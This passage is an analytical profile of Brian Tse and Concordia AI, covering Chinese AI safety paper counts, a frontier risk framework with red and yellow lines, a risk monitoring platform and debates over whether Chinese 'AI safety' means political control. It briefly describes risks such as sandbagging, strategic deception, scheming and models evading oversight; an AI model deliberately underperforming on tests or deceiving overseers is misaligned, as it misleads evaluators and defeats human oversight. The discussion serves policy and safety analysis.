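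| May 2024 | nearly 15 (six-month average) | 11 | Zhou, Ng and Tse |
| End of 2024 | 18 (2024 average) | 24 | Concordia AI |
| 2025 | about 36 (June 2025) | about 31 | EconoTimes; The Cognitive Revolution |
| July 2026 | 57 (April 2026) | 28 | EconoTimes |

The growth in papers is too large to be explained by chance, though the last two figures are for single months and the earlier ones are averages. If papers appear independently of one another, a monthly count of 57 will typically vary by seven or eight in either direction by chance. The table also gives no total for Chinese AI research, so it doesn't show whether safety's share of that research grew.

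The number of groups is a worse guide. It rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December, but Concordia's collection of papers covered about 13 months in May and 20 in December. If Concordia counted over the whole period, as its description suggests, some of the increase came from the longer window. A professor who guided one paper every six months would have had two by May and three by December, enough to enter the list without working any faster. Concordia thought the increase could mean that more researchers were making safety their main subject. The later fall from about 31 groups to 28, while output kept rising, may reflect a change in the rules or a concentration of work in fewer places. Twenty of the 28 groups in 2026 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab alone co-wrote about a tenth of the papers.

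Concordia was also measuring a field it was trying to enlarge, which gave it a reason to find progress. The 2023 edition cited discussions at that year's Beijing Academy conference as a sign that frontier risks had become a common topic in China, but Concordia had co-hosted the safety forum there. The forum was still evidence of interest, since the academy had agreed to hold it. Concordia's paper counts deserve more trust than its general impressions because readers can check them against its public database.

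Even an accurate count of papers is weak evidence of what companies do with their own models, as Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledged in 2024. They reported that Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described efforts to make their models follow human intentions and avoid toxic content, but had not described any tests for more extreme dangers. They also warned that they could not verify a claim by Ant Group, a financial technology company, that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics.

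## Leading Concordia AI today

Concordia describes AI safety in China, and since 2025 it has also co-written a risk framework for developers and begun testing their models. Tse runs it while holding five advisory posts, which GovAI lists without dates, duties or pay. Three are with Chinese bodies that have close ties to the state.

### Advisory posts

Tse advises the World AI Conference (WAIC) on AI governance. WAIC, held in Shanghai each July, is China's largest AI gathering and serves as a trade fair and a diplomatic event. At the 2025 conference, the organisers published an action plan for global AI governance and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, but no public evidence links Tse to either.

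He is also an expert member of the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, where Concordia earlier became deputy chief expert. In December 2024 the alliance published voluntary safety commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models and be open about how they work. Seventeen companies signed at first and five more had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's WAIC.

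Tse's third Chinese post is with the China Association for Science and Technology, the official federation of the country's scientific societies, where he serves the national think tank as an expert on AI. The post could matter a good deal because scientists have unusual influence on Chinese policy. Tse said on The Cognitive Revolution that several academics worried about catastrophic risks had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. But there is no public record of his advice to the think tank.

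Tse's other two posts are outside China. He is still a policy affiliate of GovAI and sits on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which met in May 2026. The exchange's work appears in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets research priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them, and preparing society for failures.

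Tse also used to belong to the consultative network of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a wider circle of experts around the body. In 2018 he had doubted that the UN could keep up with technology and preferred agreements between firms or laboratories. Joining the network doesn't prove that he changed his mind, since it probably required little of him. When the podcast's host asked in 2025 whose work he admired, he named the 2023 summit in Britain, the international scientific report that came out of it, and two series of meetings between scientists, none of which is a UN body. However, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the UN has traditionally been Beijing's preferred forum. Anyone who wants a hearing in Beijing therefore has a reason to take part in the UN's work.

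### The risk framework

Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and published version 1.0 at WAIC in July 2025. The framework is voluntary guidance for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who follow it identify severe risks, set thresholds for them, test their models against those thresholds and add safeguards where the results show a need.

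There are two kinds of threshold. A red line marks a danger that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning of it. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control how it releases the model. In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both. The lines cover seven areas:

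- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion

The framework is based on the "AI-45° Law" of Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. This is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that progress follows the 45-degree line on a graph of the two. It is more a slogan than a measurement, because capability and safety have no common unit and the angle therefore depends on the scale chosen for each axis. The red and yellow lines are more useful because a developer can test whether a model has crossed one.

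A yellow line helps only if a model reaches it well before the red one and somebody tests the model in between. If one generation of models improves enough to pass both lines, the developer gets no warning. A model could also look safer than it is by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The project's F1.5 update includes sandbagging among its risks, according to the project's website, AI45Lab.

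The first round of tests covered 18 leading models, all of which fell into the green and yellow zones. A later technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), extended the work to AI agents that interact on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and tentatively concluded that interacting there did not make them less safe.

In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a shorter article for AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest called the project a significant step forward for risk evaluation in China, though they thought the field there was still much less developed than in the US and Britain. The laboratory had used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Tse wanted this kind of similarity, and told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted a single global framework for frontier AI, comparable to the safety standards that airlines follow wherever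 they fly. The science is not ready for that yet. In February 2026 he co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), on what remains unsolved when developers apply ordinary risk management to frontier AI.

### The monitoring platform

Concordia also runs its own tests. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers and gives each model a Risk Index in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia repeats the tests and reports on the trends because one-off evaluations by outsiders cannot show whether models are becoming safer.

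Concordia published the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest index recorded so far had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A running maximum like this can never fall. If one model scores 60 and its safer successor scores 40, the maximum stays at 60, so it reflects the worst model to date and is a poor guide to the typical one.

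OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every domain. The indices of three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose sharply and then fell in some domains. For example, Tse said on the podcast that DeepSeek's V3 model refused about 11% of one set of harmful biology questions, but the later V3.1 refused more than half, around the median for all models.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse usually starts with a request, which a developer can train a model to recognise and refuse. A model may deceive its users or evade oversight when nobody has asked for anything harmful, so there is no obvious request to refuse.

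Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with rises of 17% to 50% in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. New versions of such platforms often contain new tests, so the two sets of figures are comparable only if Concordia rescored older models in the same way.

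The launch came during an unusually political WAIC. Xi Jinping gave the keynote, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) described as a sign of how much the government cared about shaping global AI development. At the conference, Concordia held a Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, the Chinese policy adviser Xue Lan and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open-weight models, global governance and AI that improves itself.

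### Tse's public case

In August 2025, Tse wrote an article for American readers in Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025). He rejected the argument that the US need not bother with AI safety because China doesn't, calling it "flawed logic" that helped excuse a reckless race. He said Chinese leaders saw safety as a prerequisite for speed, and quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had compared AI to a car that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes.

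His evidence was mostly about the government. Xi had chaired a Politburo study session in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before developers released generative AI and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years.

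This refutes the claim that China does nothing. It is weaker evidence that China is dealing with catastrophic risks, because a regulator can remove thousands of products, none of which could cause a catastrophe. The emergency plan is his best example, since it groups AI with dangers that kill people.

Tse went further on the podcast and questioned whether China was racing towards AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed to spread AI through the economy and did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He said Chinese companies cared more about useful applications, profit and technological self-sufficiency. But companies can race without stating an end goal. Tse said the main Chinese developers closely followed Western progress, and both sides compete on largely the same abilities.

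The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the harder objection that many American officials would accept all this and still not trust the Communist Party to pass up a decisive military advantage. Tse replied that China's best models were largely open to examination, that private companies built the leading systems in both countries, and that many of the top researchers knew one another. Openness is an advantage over American secrecy, but it extends only to the models that developers choose to release, and Labenz pointed out that neither side could see what the other was doing in its data centres.

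Labenz then asked about *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argued that each great power could deter the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. Tse agreed that dominance was a bad goal but saw two problems with the threat. First, nobody can say exactly when a rival has begun a dangerous bid for superintelligence, whereas a nuclear test or missile launch is easy to detect. Second, data centres are among a country's most valuable assets, so threatening to destroy them comes close to declaring a willingness to go to war.

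He proposed three steps instead. Countries would agree on things advanced AI must not do, such as replicating itself or helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. They would keep testing for early signs of danger and share the most important results. They would agree in advance on what to do when a model crossed a threshold. Tse had already signed the Shanghai Consensus, a July 2025 statement in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for verifiable red lines.

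His first objection to the sabotage plan also applies to his own plan, because a breach of a red line on self-replication is no easier to observe from abroad than a bid for superintelligence. Shared testing would help, but a country would still have to trust that its rival had tested its strongest model and reported the result honestly. The advantage of Tse's plan is that a false suspicion would lead to an argument over test results, whereas under the sabotage plan it might lead to war.

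Labenz asked how Tse could tell whether international dialogue was working. Tse suggested two signs: whether participants raised urgent issues that nobody had discussed before, and whether they produced a consensus document. He said policymakers at a recent dialogue on crises had been surprised that AI might enable large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within a few years. Both signs measure what people say, and a laboratory could endorse every document without changing how it trains its models.

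Tse has said less in public in 2026. At WAIC, he told Sixth Tone that many experts feared threats and misuse were developing faster than society's defences (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*, 2026). He also said China was positioning itself as "an architect of multilateral AI governance".

Tse doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the China–US dialogue on AI that Xi and Donald Trump agreed to in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) welcomed it as a chance to end a two-year freeze in formal talks, but warned that the agenda and participants were still unclear. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Tse's plan is broader, as it would also restrict what the two governments and their companies build. Xiao Qian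 of Tsinghua University was closer to his ideas in suggesting technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

### Does "AI safety" mean political control?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project has argued that Western researchers misread what Chinese officials mean by AI safety. In March 2025 China published standards that require developers to test their systems with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". According to sample questions that one of the drafters helped write, advocating human rights can threaten state power.

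Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock answers praising the government's work and named no programmes. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also praised the government's efforts. He concluded that the state's first priority was political control, even though the standards also protect users from ordinary harms.

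This is a serious problem for part of Tse's case. The assessments he praised in Time rely on such tests, and on the podcast he cited the 31 risks as evidence that Chinese regulation was thorough, without mentioning that political ones came first. He also conceded that Chinese companies focused their safety work mainly on those 31 risks. Most had published no results on loss of control or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. He thought the burden of complying with the existing rules made companies less willing to do extra safety work. If so, the content rules may be slowing the kind of safety work he wants.

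He replied that the government's emergency plan shows it does not see AI only as a matter of content, and that regulators could add new dangers to the existing tests. China has since moved somewhat in that direction. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). A September column in Jewish World Review also described official concern shifting from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take, but its source was Concordia's annual report, so it is not independent support.

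Colville and Tse can both be right, because a government may fear both dissent and AI that escapes control. But the total number of standards or removed products is weak evidence of the second fear. A better measure would count only rules that require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to delay models that fail. The most detailed Chinese guidance on such risks was still only a recommendation when Tse described it in 2025.

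### Will anyone keep the promises?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest accepted that many Chinese experts were sincerely worried but doubted that this worry would lead to much. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of the alliance's own commitments, although Concordia had described the new signatories as joining the original 17.

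Singer and colleagues had similar doubts about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It had no dedicated staff or budget and mostly represented China abroad. They suspected that the government supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

Concordia's staff also wrote that companies gave "relatively generic" descriptions of how they carried out the alliance's commitments, and that the 2025 revision did not define the frontier risks it mentioned. There has been some progress since then. Concordia's newsletters from September and October 2026 covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. These changes in what companies do matter more than new signatures, and would matter still more if the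 companies published their thresholds and the test results behind each decision.

### Can Tse criticise the bodies he advises?

Tse has a great deal to lose by offending the Chinese government, which could probably end his positions in China. Concordia also needs access to officials and state-backed laboratories for most of its work. In 2019 he defended government involvement in safety research but did not say how a researcher should handle a disagreement with officials.

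The podcast shows a little of how Tse handles sensitive subjects. He explained that at least 96% of a chatbot's answers to certain questions had to be acceptable to regulators. Labenz asked whether the remaining 4% was a concession on political speech. Tse answered that early drafts had demanded almost perfect truthfulness, which industry considered impossible. When Labenz asked about the government's control over what people then shared online, Tse briefly agreed that there were several layers of control, then turned to a Beijing rule on medical chatbots. Labenz said he was choosing his words carefully because Tse was in China. Tse may simply have found medicine a better example, but anyone relying on him for a full account of Chinese AI policy should allow for such omissions.

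He and his staff are much more open on technical subjects, and have volunteered findings and criticism that a mere spokesman would have had little reason to offer. Concordia has published results in which American models looked safer than Chinese ones. Tse advises both the alliance and WAIC, but Concordia's staff have questioned the alliance's commitments and written that the practical effect of WAIC's 2025 action plan was uncertain. Tse has also said publicly that most Chinese companies had not shared results on the worst dangers.

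He also said he felt "pretty mainstream" in China when he promoted international cooperation. That is good for his cause, but it means that promoting cooperation has not seriously tested his independence. Neither has criticizing company safety, which the government may well welcome.

Concordia would give strong evidence of its independence if it promptly published a bad result for Shanghai AI Lab, its partner on the framework, in the same detail it gives for other developers. Publicly opposing a government decision that weakened safety rules would also be strong evidence, especially if Concordia did so in Chinese and before officials changed course. A list of its funders and clients would let readers check for conflicts of interest. Results that disappeared after a complaint would suggest dependence, as would criticisms that Concordia published in English but left out of the Chinese version.
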